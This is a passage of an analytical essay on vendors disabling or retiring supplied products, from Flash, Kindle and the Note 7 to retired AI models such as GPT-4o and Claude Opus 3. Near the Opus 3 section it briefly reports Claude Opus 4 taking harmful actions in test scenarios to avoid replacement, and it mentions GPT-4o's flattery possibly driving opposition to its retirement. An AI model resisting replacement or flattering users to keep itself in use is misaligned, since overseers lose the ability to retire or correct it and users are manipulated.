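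No published study appears to have measured how much security the date check added. Chrome, Edge and Firefox dropped Flash soon afterwards, so for people with up-to-date browsers, Adobe's check brought the end forward by only one or two weeks, and most of the harm would have happened anyway. Without the check, South African taxpayers who used Chrome would have lost their forms a week later. The check made a lasting difference in Internet Explorer 11 and in old browsers that no longer updated, where an unpatched plug-in was risky and where companies were most likely to have kept an old application running.

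The security argument for the shutdown is weakest for isolated machines. Malicious advertisements could not reach a factory computer that had no internet connection and used Flash only to display one control page. That computer was about as safe on 12 January as on the day before, but a recent copy of Flash would still have stopped working. HARMAN similarly says of its own edition that an attacker should be unable to exploit even a known flaw if the player opens only files that the customer controls. The shutdown probably affected fewer isolated machines than it seems, because a computer that had been offline since before June 2020 would not have received the date check unless someone had installed a newer version by hand.

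Adobe could defend the shutdown by citing its three years' notice and the exemptions. The allow list was free and worked offline, so it suited the factory computer well, but the owner had to know it existed. The notice was also less generous than it sounds, because Adobe published the date of the block so late.

The notice was most useful to people who could rewrite a Flash application, and they were often not the people who suffered when it stopped. A taxpayer could not convert the tax authority's forms, and a hospital or bank that used BMC's software had to wait for BMC. The exemptions varied just as much:

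| Who needed Flash | What they could still use | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Home user outside China | Adobe's allow list; Ruffle for files it can play | No support from Adobe; the user had to edit a system file |
| Company with its own Flash application | The allow list; HARMAN's edition | No patches with the first; a licence fee for the second |
| Company with a supplier's Flash product | The supplier's new version; HARMAN's packaged browser, if the supplier supported it | The supplier set the timetable |
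| South African taxpayer | The tax authority's browser | About two weeks' wait; Windows only |
| User in mainland China | Zhongcheng's edition | The helper program and its advertisements |

Adobe's decision to end support was reasonable, despite the further objection that Adobe created the danger it then cited. Copies of Flash did go unpatched because Adobe stopped patching them, and HARMAN and Zhongcheng showed that somebody could still maintain the program. But Adobe had given Flash Player away for years, and it is hard to see why it should have owed everyone free patches indefinitely, especially when the main browsers were about to drop the plug-in.

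Disabling installed copies needs a better reason than ending support does, because it takes away something that works. Adobe had such a reason for ordinary home computers, whose owners rarely needed Flash and might never have heard that it had become unsafe. For people who did need Flash, the block was acceptable largely because they could override it with an allow list. HARMAN calls the term "kill switch" simplistic for this reason. Without the allow list, Adobe would have disabled working tools on machines with almost no security risk, and its case would have been much weaker.

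## Revlon's software, Kindle books and the Galaxy Note 7: when a vendor may disable what it has supplied

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether Adobe was entitled to disable installed copies of Flash Player. Three older disputes are more useful because somebody objected each time, and the vendor had to defend itself, compensate people or change its plans. In 1990 a small software company switched off Revlon's warehouse system over an unpaid bill. In 2009 Amazon deleted books from customers' Kindles, and in 2016 Samsung stopped its dangerous Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging.

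### Logisticon collects a debt by telephone

Revlon, the cosmetics company, hired Logisticon in 1989 to develop inventory software for two warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon complained that the software never worked properly, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). On 9 October 1990, Revlon told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would pay nothing more until Logisticon fixed the faults. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by phone, used its access codes and disabled the software.

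Revlon had no warning of the shutdown. A few hours later, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, sent a fax offering to restore the system once the two companies agreed on payment. Revlon called this extortion. The warehouses were idle for three days, and hundreds of workers went home, before Logisticon restored the software on 19 October. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and the goods that Revlon claimed it could not ship at up to $60 million.

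Revlon sued on 22 October. Gallagher argued that a company with annual sales of under $20 million had no other leverage against one with sales of $3 billion. That may well have been true, and Revlon had been using the software for months. But Logisticon decided for itself that Revlon was in the wrong, and did damage far greater than the debt. The next hearing was set for 15 November. The case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether Logisticon was entitled to act as it did.

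### The rules for "electronic self-help"

Lawyers call what Logisticon did electronic self-help, meaning that a supplier enforces its rights electronically without first going to court. American courts had rarely considered it. A 2001 agenda for the drafters of a model law, published by the law firm Steptoe, cites only a few cases, in which courts generally allowed self-help if the contract or some other law permitted it. Lenders and leasing companies already had a similar power over physical goods. They could disable a machine on a defaulting customer's premises without notice, as long as they did not breach the peace.

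The model law was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, or UCITA, a set of rules for software contracts. A national conference of lawyers, judges and law professors wrote it for state legislatures to adopt. The conference approved a first version in August 1999, according to *Contracts*, a page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A year later, the conference ruled out self-help for software sold in shops but kept it for software that companies bought, according to Nextgov's *UCITA gets slight modification* (2000).

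Virginia, one of only two states to adopt UCITA, still had these rules in August 2026. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a supplier that has cancelled a business customer's licence may disable the software only on these conditions:

- The customer agreed to that specific term. Accepting the licence as a whole is not enough.
- The supplier gave 45 days' notice to a person the customer had named, and described the alleged breach. The model law required only 15 days.
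- The supplier has no reason to know that the shutdown will substantially harm public health or safety, or do grave harm to outsiders.
- No court has forbidden it. A court can do so even if the licence allows self-help.

Logisticon would have failed this test just because it gave Revlon no notice. A supplier that gives no notice can also owe the customer for wider losses, such as lost sales, even if the contract excludes liability for them. Revlon's losses might have been many times the unpaid bill.

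Some critics objected to the mechanism itself. In a letter quoted in Linux Today's *The Fine Print in UCITA*, Barbara Simons, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, and the security expert Eugene Spafford warned state lawmakers that outsiders might also find a way to use any remote shutdown a vendor built in. Flash's date check did not create this risk, because it took no commands from outside.

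In 2002 the conference gave way and banned self-help in the model law altogether. According to its announcement, reproduced in *Amendments to UCITA approved*, vendors would instead get a faster route through the courts. But the ban did not automatically change the law in Virginia and Maryland, the two states that had adopted UCITA. Miriam Nisbet, who led a group opposed to UCITA, considered the ban too narrow. She told the Associated Press, in Government Technology's *Group OKs Changes for Internet Commerce*, that it applied only when a customer ended a licence agreement. Her group feared that companies could still disable software for "perceived misuse" after reasonable notice.

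By then several states, including Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia, had passed "bomb shelter" laws to stop anyone enforcing UCITA there, according to Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003). The conference stopped promoting UCITA in August 2003. UCITA's rules are therefore better evidence of what American lawyers came to think was fair than of what the law requires in most states.

### Amazon deletes Orwell

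In 2009 Amazon received a demand to remove unauthorised editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its Kindle store. It also remotely deleted the copies that customers had already bought. According to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*, almost 2,000 customers were refunded the full price of $0.99. The article dates these events to June, which seems to be a month too early. Geist (2009), in *Amazon Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Kindle Deletion*, reported the resulting lawsuit on 31 July, and International Business Times' *Amazon settles Kindle lawsuit over 1984 copy* also places the filing in July.

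One of the customers, 17-year-old Justin Gawronski, was reading *1984* for his summer homework and had made "copious notes" on his copy. Losing the book made the notes useless because they no longer referred to any passage, according to the lawsuit as quoted in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). He and another customer, Antoine Bruguier, also complained that Amazon had never told Kindle users it could delete their books.

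Under Amazon's licence agreement, customers licensed e-books and did not own them, and Amazon reserved the right to alter the service. Lawyers disagreed over whether this allowed Amazon to delete a book a customer had paid for. EFF thought Amazon appeared to have broken its own terms. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

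In September, Amazon offered to restore the books or pay $30, according to TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), though International Business Times reported that customers could have both. The restored copies would include any notes. The settlement, filed in a Seattle court on 25 September, gave $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the lead firm promised its share to charity. Subject to the court's approval, Amazon also agreed not to delete or modify works on Kindles bought and used in the United States, with four exceptions:

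- The user consents.
- The user asks for a refund or fails to pay.
- A court or regulator orders it.
- It is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or the network, for example by removing harmful code.

These terms would have ruled out the Orwell deletion. Amazon had a complaint about the editions but no reported court order. It had refunded customers, but the refund exception applies only when the customer requests the refund, and nobody had.

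According to InformationWeek, the promise excluded program code, blogs and anything a publisher intends to replace with newer content. Amazon therefore gave up much of its power over books but kept its freedom to change or disable the programs on the same device.

### Samsung stops a phone from charging

The Galaxy Note 7 went on sale in August 2016 for $850 or more, and some of its batteries soon overheated and caught fire. Samsung announced a recall in September, but some of the replacement phones had the same problem. On 13 October it extended the recall to every Note 7 in the United States, about 1.9 million phones. By then it had received 96 American reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016). That is about one report of overheating for every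 20,000 phones, a small risk for any one owner, but a fire also endangers everyone else in the building.

Owners could get a refund or a different phone. Samsung (2016) added a credit, on terms the commission had approved, of up to $100 for those who chose another Samsung phone and $25 for everyone else. Elliot Kaye, the commission's chairman, reminded owners that they could get a full refund.

By 9 December, owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones, leaving at most about 133,000. That day, Samsung (2016) announced that an update starting on 19 December would stop the remaining American phones from charging and from working as mobile devices.

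Mobile carriers controlled when the update reached their customers, and Verizon, the largest US carrier, refused to send it. Verizon said it did not want to leave any owners who had no other phone unable to reach family or emergency services, according to a statement quoted in *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices* (Pressman, 2016). Six days later it changed its mind without giving a reason, according to *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2016). But it held the update back until 5 January so that customers could still make calls over the holidays (Verizon, 2016). T-Mobile chose 27 December, AT&T 5 January and Sprint 8 January (MacRumors, 2016).

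Samsung took a milder step in Britain. From 15 December, an update there limited charging to 30% of the battery's capacity, according to MacRumors' *Samsung to Cap Note7 Battery Charging at 30% in UK* (2016). Owners could still call an ambulance, but would find the frequent charging a nuisance. Samsung intended the update both to reduce the risk and to push people into replacing the phone. This suggests that a vendor can sometimes restrict a product without disabling it completely.

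### What made the difference

Six conditions do most of the work in these disputes, and Flash can be set beside them.

| Condition | Revlon, 1990 | Kindle, 2009 | Note 7, 2016 | Flash, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from continued use | None | None | Fire, including to bystanders | Attacks through unpatched flaws; very little on isolated machines |
| Notice | None | None reported | Ten days before the first updates, after a two-month recall | Over three years for end of support; much less for the block |
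| Refund | None; the bill was in dispute | $0.99 | Full price | Nothing to refund |
| Consent in the licence | Disputed licensing rights | Unclear | Not the basis for the update | Users accepted updates, often without knowing about the date check |
| Replacement | None | None at first; later the same book | Another phone | Newer web technology, if somebody converted the content |
| Who decided | Logisticon alone | Amazon, after a complaint | Samsung and the carriers, during a recall overseen by a regulator | Adobe, while browser makers made their own plans to drop Flash |

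Danger matters most, because it can justify disabling a product whose owner wants to keep it. The remaining Note 7 owners had ignored two months of warnings and refund offers, and Samsung could reasonably disable their phones anyway because the phones might burn other people. Logisticon and Amazon had no such reason. Logisticon wanted payment, and Amazon wanted to correct its mistake in selling the books.

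A refund helps only if the user's main loss is the price, as it was for most Note 7 owners. Gawronski's book cost 99 cents, but he also lost his homework, which mattered more to him. Revlon's losses had little to do with what the software cost. A refund doesn't restore the work people have built on a product. They need time to move that work, or a replacement that can use it.

Consent to a licence can mean less than it seems, because few people read licences. Virginia's requirement of separate agreement to remote shutdown is sensible because a company that signs such a clause at least knows it exists. A vendor could ask consumers for the same separate agreement, but UCITA's drafters evidently doubted that it would mean much, and banned self-help in the mass market even where the customer had agreed.

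Who decides matters most when the facts are in dispute. Logisticon and Revlon disagreed about whether the software worked, and a judge could have heard both sides before anyone lost a day's sales. Nobody seriously disputed that the Note 7 could catch fire, but Verizon viewed the risks differently from Samsung and used its control of the update to give customers more time.

These disputes suggest a rough rule, though three cases are too few to establish it. A vendor may disable a product against its owner's wishes if continued use endangers people and the owner has had a fair chance to get a refund or replacement. Without such a danger, the vendor needs the owner's specific agreement and must give reasonable notice, and a court should settle any disagreement over whether the agreed grounds for disabling the product exist.

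### Flash against the same conditions

For home computers, Adobe's block resembles the Note 7 update more than the Kindle deletion. Attackers had used Flash flaws for years, and an infected computer can be used to attack others. But the danger was less direct than a battery fire because it depended on somebody finding and exploiting a new flaw. Isolated computers were also hardly exposed to it, whereas any Note 7 battery could catch fire.

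Adobe's position is weakest on consent. Users got the date check by accepting security updates, which is much less than the separate agreement that Virginia law requires. That law probably would not have applied to Flash, though, because it concerns suppliers that cancel a licence, and Adobe did not accuse its users of breaking theirs.

The allow list partly made up for this because it gave users a way around the shutdown, whereas Revlon and Gawronski had to wait for their vendors to restore what they had taken away.

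Adobe also had less to gain than Logisticon, because it was not disabling software to collect a debt. The block may have brought some business to HARMAN, its licensing partner, but the free exemption makes it hard to describe the block as pressure to pay.

An AI developer that cites Flash as a precedent would therefore need to show a comparable danger. Being able to disable its models would not be enough, since Logisticon and Amazon could also disable what they had supplied.

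### What the law now requires

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets a general rule for digital content or services that a trader supplies to consumers over a period of time. The trader may change the product beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The trader must also explain the change clearly and charge nothing extra.

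Stricter rules apply if the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use. Suppose a photo-editing subscription will no longer open a customer's older files. The company must tell the customer reasonably far in advance, in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right to end the contract doesn't apply if the company lets the customer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

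Article 19 did not govern the Flash block, because it covers only contracts made from January 2022 onwards. It would also have done little for people who relied on Flash, since its main remedy is the right to end the contract, and that is of little use to someone who paid nothing and wants the program to keep working. It is also unclear how far the article covers complete disablement, because it deals with modifying a product and seems to assume that something usable remains.

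The United States has no equivalent general rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), an FTC staff paper, applies those tests to internet-connected products. Staff looked at 184 products, from light bulbs to blood glucose monitors, and spent up to three minutes on each product's web page looking for how long the maker would supply software updates. They found no answer on 163 of the pages (88.6%). One page offered "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021, according to another page on the maker's site.

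In the staff's view, a company may be deceiving buyers if it suggests that a product will work for a certain time but does not disclose how long it will provide the updates the product needs. Withholding updates may be unfair if it causes substantial harm that buyers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The paper creates no new duties. It covers products that stop working for lack of updates, not those a vendor deliberately disables with an update, although the tests for deception and unfairness could apply there too.

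Federal warranty law may give buyers a further claim if a product has a written warranty and costs more than $15. That rule does not cover a free program like Flash Player, but the tests for deception and unfairness have no minimum price.

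## GPT-4o and Claude: retiring models that run on the developer's servers

Customers already had Flash Player, the Kindle books and the Galaxy Note 7 when the vendors acted. A hosted model stays in the data centre, so the provider can retire it by no longer answering requests for it.

### What happens on the retirement date

Suppose a shop has a program that uses Claude to draft replies to customers' emails. The program does not contain the model. It reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and each email is handled roughly like this:

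1. The program sends a request to Anthropic's server. The request contains the email, a key that identifies the shop's account and the exact name of a model, such as claude-3-haiku-20240307.
2. The server checks whether it offers that model to that account.
3. Until the retirement date, the server passes the email to machines that hold the model's weights and returns a draft.
4. After that date, it returns an error. On Anthropic's own API this is a "404 not_found_error", with the same number that websites use for a missing page.

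Nothing on the shop's computer has changed. The program still starts and still sends its requests, but it no longer gets any drafts.

The ways around Adobe's block would not help here. Setting back the shop's clock wouldn't affect the server, and an older version of the program would still need the same missing model. Administrators could make exceptions to Flash's block with an allow list, but only Anthropic could make one for the shop.

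The repair is often small. In Kim's study of public code, applications that only sent text to a model needed a median of six new lines, and most projects just replaced the old model's name. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and in 8% of the genuine changes that Kim's coders checked, the program had hidden the error from its users. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Of the fixes made after a shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

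### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for image generators and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for its current models, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its minimum notice is 60 days, and every retirement date it set in 2026 was 60 to 62 days after the notice, whereas users of Claude 2 had six months' notice in 2025.

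Longer notice probably helps. Kim estimates that 89% of the changes away from Anthropic's models came after the shutdown date, compared with about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Some of that difference may be because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which gave people a reason to plan earlier. Even with 183 days' notice, 97% of the changes away from one OpenAI preview model came after its shutdown date.

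Customers rarely switch providers when a model is retired. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model were to another company's model, so providers have little commercial reason to give customers more time.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to replace. If an insurer trains a version of GPT-4o on its own claims letters, that version stays on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI shuts it down along with the base model. The insurer still has its letters but must train another model on them. Kim's fine-tuned applications, of which there were only 62, needed a median of 693 new lines of code. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Even active customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o stop working on 14 January.

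Some customers can get more time by buying dedicated capacity from OpenAI or using a cloud partner with later end dates. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, gives 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o models on Microsoft's cloud, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

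On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It could do this quickly because it still had the weights and the machines to run them, and no user had to install anything.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One user, who had treated the model as a partner in a creative business, called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others objected to having no say: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

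Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. The study can show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to appear together, and the posts came from just 381 accounts. Still, letting users stay on the old model for a while would have addressed many of these complaints, including those about work.

Even after GPT-4o returned, users could lose access to it for some messages without OpenAI retiring it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

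After the August protest, OpenAI also promised substantial notice before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The minimum notice periods on OpenAI's developer page cover the API, not ChatGPT. But two weeks is hard to call substantial when OpenAI had brought the model back because subscribers needed more time.

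OpenAI explained that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so the share among people who could choose it was presumably higher.

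After the retirement, old GPT-4o conversations continued with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

### The API shutdown

GPT-4o remained available through the API, where users could still pay for it by the request, but OpenAI had offered several versions under that name. In mid-February, after about three months' notice, OpenAI also retired chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024. Anyone who moved to the API to keep the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT therefore got an older version.

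OpenAI will shut down the last standard API versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It dates the notice 14 October 2026, three months earlier, although its own rules require at least six months for generally available models. The rules allow a faster timetable only for safety or compliance reasons, and OpenAI's page cites neither. OpenAI might count these versions as specialised variants rather than generally available models, but none of its examples of such variants is an ordinary model like GPT-4o. On 30 October, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the complaint looks justified under the published rules.

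| Where people used GPT-4o | When it stopped or will stop |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a subscription | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT with a subscription | 13 February 2026, after a few days' break in August 2025 |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT | Mid-February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business, enterprise and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
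| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| Fine-tuned versions on Microsoft's cloud | 31 March 2027 |

### What the protesters wanted

The campaign continued after February. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts. In 42% of the posts that made an explicit demand, campaigners wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In 46%, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in only about 1% they asked for compensation or similar redress. These figures are provisional, because the AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking its reliability. They also cover only campaigners, so they don't measure how ordinary users felt.

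About 3.5% of the posts with demands asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes how a campaigner called BlueBeba turned this into a detailed proposal in October 2026. OpenAI would publish the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods, and would no longer have to run them. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but too valuable ever to release.

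That complaint has some merit, since a model that no longer earns much should cost less to give away. But OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them, even if people used them harmfully, and anyone who thinks GPT-4o itself was bad for some users would be right to hesitate about releasing it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in several GPT models, interprets the protest against GPT-4o's retirement as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model good at pleasing people can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, the protest is a sign that OpenAI was right to retire the model.

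This explains only part of the protest. Some users in Lai's sample had built their work around GPT-4o, and 28% of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Grief can also be a real harm even if the attachment was unwise. If OpenAI believed some users had become dependent on the model, it had a reason to withdraw it gradually and help them adjust, but two weeks left little time for that.

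### Claude Opus 3 retires but stays available

Anthropic announced on 30 June 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3, and did so on 5 January 2026. It removed the model from the standard API but kept it available to all paying users of claude.ai, its chat service. Developers could still apply for API access, which Anthropic intended to grant liberally. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found this model especially interesting.

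When a provider lists a model as "retired", customers can no longer count on using it through the usual route, though some people may still have access to it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. While it has those weights, Anthropic can reverse a retirement by loading them onto servers again. A company that deleted the only copies would have to train the model again, and probably wouldn't get quite the same one.

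The commitment is useful, but it obliges Anthropic only to store the weights, not to run them. A customer whose program has stopped working therefore gains nothing until Anthropic offers the model again. OpenAI's deprecation page contains no similar promise, though OpenAI must keep at least some weights if it wants to sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

### Is retirement justified?

Cost is the strongest reason for retirement. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs processors with its weights in memory, even when few people use it, and those processors could be running a newer model. Adobe did not have this expense, because installed copies of Flash ran on users' computers. Retiring a hosted model is easier to defend than disabling installed software, because the provider stops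 paying to run the model, whereas leaving the software alone costs the vendor nothing.

AI companies could charge more for old models. That can work when enough people want one, and OpenAI's dedicated capacity and Anthropic's treatment of Opus 3 are steps in that direction. But for a little-used model, the price might be higher than anyone would pay. In late 2025, GPT-4o's price already gave developers who used it a reason to switch, because it cost $2.50 per million input tokens (pieces of words), twice as much as the newer GPT-5.1.

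OpenAI has also cited convenience. Its email about the 2026 API shutdowns, quoted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, gave better reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons. These matter to new customers, who face a long list of models, but do little for customers whose applications already work. OpenAI could simplify the choice for new customers by hiding old models from them instead of shutting those models down.

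Safety is a more serious argument for retiring GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model too flattering. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not behave as its developers should want. Roon also argued that it could reinforce users' delusions. If Roon is right, leaving the model in ChatGPT would have put vulnerable people at risk, as leaving unpatched Flash on home computers did.

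But OpenAI did not give this as its reason for the February retirement. It cited low use and better replacements, let business customers keep the model for another seven weeks, and left it in the API for most of another year. Companies do not usually treat an urgent danger this way, although dependence may well be less of a problem in business software than in private chats. The April rollback also shows that a provider can sometimes correct a hosted model without retiring it.

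Retiring a model also hurts researchers, who can no longer repeat old experiments on it or compare it with other models. Access on request, as with Opus 3, would solve most of this problem at modest cost. Storing the weights is not enough, because outside researchers can't use them.

Anthropic adds two concerns about the models themselves. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when the test left it no better option. Anthropic thinks training should address this, but that less drastic retirements may also help. That benefit is plausible at best, since nobody has shown that storing a model's weights makes a future model behave better in such a test.

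The other concern is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its reasons. It now interviews models before retirement. Opus 3's answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. Such answers are weak evidence that the model wants anything, and they justify little more than a newsletter. Storing the weights costs little and lets Anthropic revisit the decision if better evidence appears.

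A provider can still generally retire hosted models without doing wrong, because its customers have been using a service, and a service can end. It owes them the notice it promised, and more help if it encouraged them to build on the model or confide in it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users too little notice. Anthropic gave Opus 3's users ample time but has not committed to doing the same for every model.

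### Moxie, a robot that needed a server

Anthropic has promised to store weights only for as long as the company exists. Embodied, a much smaller firm, ran out of money after selling customers a physical product that depended on its servers.

Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, for $799. Moxie told jokes, played games and chatted with children about their feelings. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that all of this needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud. In December 2024 an investor withdrew, and Embodied announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days.

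Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that it could not offer refunds. Its terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice, and it called the warning a courtesy. It also included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

Moxie's motors, screen and microphone would all still work, but the robot would do nothing useful without the server. Embodied did not want to disable anyone's robot, and it did not need a date check or an update to do so. For a family, this was much closer to the Flash block than to the retirement of a model in ChatGPT, because a company's decision had made an object they had paid for useless in their own home.

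In the FAQ, Embodied also told owners that Moxie could not run without the cloud. But a few weeks later, in a letter titled *OpenMoxie Release*, the company announced software that let owners run a server for the robot on a home computer. Moxie first had to install update 24.10.803 to work with the new server. Embodied's own servers would close by 30 January 2025, and any robot without both the update and a home server would then stop working.

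Adobe had used updates to install the code that later blocked Flash. Embodied used one to let its robots run without the company's servers, but owners had to install it that January, while the company still existed.

The rescue was also incomplete. The instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the project, list daily missions and reading among the activities that still worked, and Story Maker among the newer ones that were missing. Owners had to install a program called Docker and manage everything through a web page, which is a lot to expect of parents who had bought a toy. But they could now remove activities their child disliked and write simple conversations of their own.

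OpenMoxie also relied on AI models outside the home. The home computer coordinated the robot, but OpenAI handled speech recognition and chat, so owners needed an OpenAI account with credit. They no longer depended on Embodied, but they now depended on OpenAI's retirement dates, including February 2027 for whisper-1, its hosted speech recognition model. Another company has since bought the rights to Moxie and offers to reactivate most of the old robots for a monthly fee, again through its own servers.

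## Gemini Nano in Chrome: AI models that a vendor installs and manages on users' devices

Gemini Nano, the small Google model in the Chrome browser, is stored on the user's own disk, unlike the AI model behind the Moxie robot. Its weights are in a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin. Chrome uses the model to warn about scams and help people write, and websites can also send it requests. Once downloaded, it needs no internet connection, according to Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026).

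Gemini Nano is the closest AI counterpart to Flash Player. Both are free and run inside a browser on the user's machine. Flash users could refuse an update and keep the version they had, but Chrome normally downloads, replaces and deletes Gemini Nano without prompting the user.

### How the model arrives

Suppose a recipe website wants to shorten its long introductions with Chrome's built-in summariser. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), a guide for web developers, describes roughly these steps:

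1. The site's code asks Chrome to create a summariser. Nothing on this computer has asked for one before, so Chrome has no model yet.
2. Chrome runs a short test on the graphics processor. A fast one gets a larger version of the model, with about 4 billion parameters (learned numbers), and a slower one gets a version with about 2 billion. Some computers can use their main processor instead, and the rest get no model.
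3. Chrome downloads the weights in the background, even if the user closes the tab. If the user closes the browser, the download resumes when it next opens, provided that is within 30 days.
4. The site sends its text to the model, which writes the summary on the user's computer.

Gemini Nano's requirements exclude many cheaper machines. In May 2026, Android Authority reported that a computer needed either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. It also needed 22 GB of free disk space and an unmetered connection. By August, Google's help page put the free space at about 20 GB (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*), although the model still took up only about 4 GB.

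Some features need a further download. Chrome's proofreading tool uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weights, a small set of extra numbers that adapts the base model to one task. Fine-tuning this way saves space because the user stores one large base model and a small addition for each task.

### How Chrome replaces and deletes it

Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time the browser starts. It keeps using the old version while the new one downloads, then switches immediately. A request in progress during the switch may fail. Each update downloads the whole model, because the weights can change so much between versions that a patch would save little.

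For the recipe site, each update in effect retires the old model without an announced date. Anthropic's customers get at least 60 days' notice, but Google's guide mentions no notice period for Gemini Nano and no way to stay on an old version. The site's code cannot detect which version a visitor has, though the visitor can look it up on an internal Chrome page. If the new model writes worse summaries, the developer may learn of it from complaints.

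Chrome also deletes the model in several situations:

| What happens | What Chrome does | What brings the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Free disk space falls too low | Deletes the model | A new request from a site or program, once there is room |
| An employer's policy turns the feature off | Deletes the model | A change of policy, then a new request |
| The computer fails Google's conditions for 30 days | Deletes the model | Meeting the conditions again, then a new request |
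| The user turns off on-device AI in Chrome's settings | Deletes the model | Turning the setting on again |
| The user deletes the file by hand | Leaves the feature on | Chrome may download the file again by itself |

The conditions in the third row may include how the model is used as well as the computer's hardware, so Chrome can delete a model that nobody has used for a month. It can also delete the model in the middle of a session, while the recipe site is waiting for a summary. Google tells developers to design their sites to handle this.

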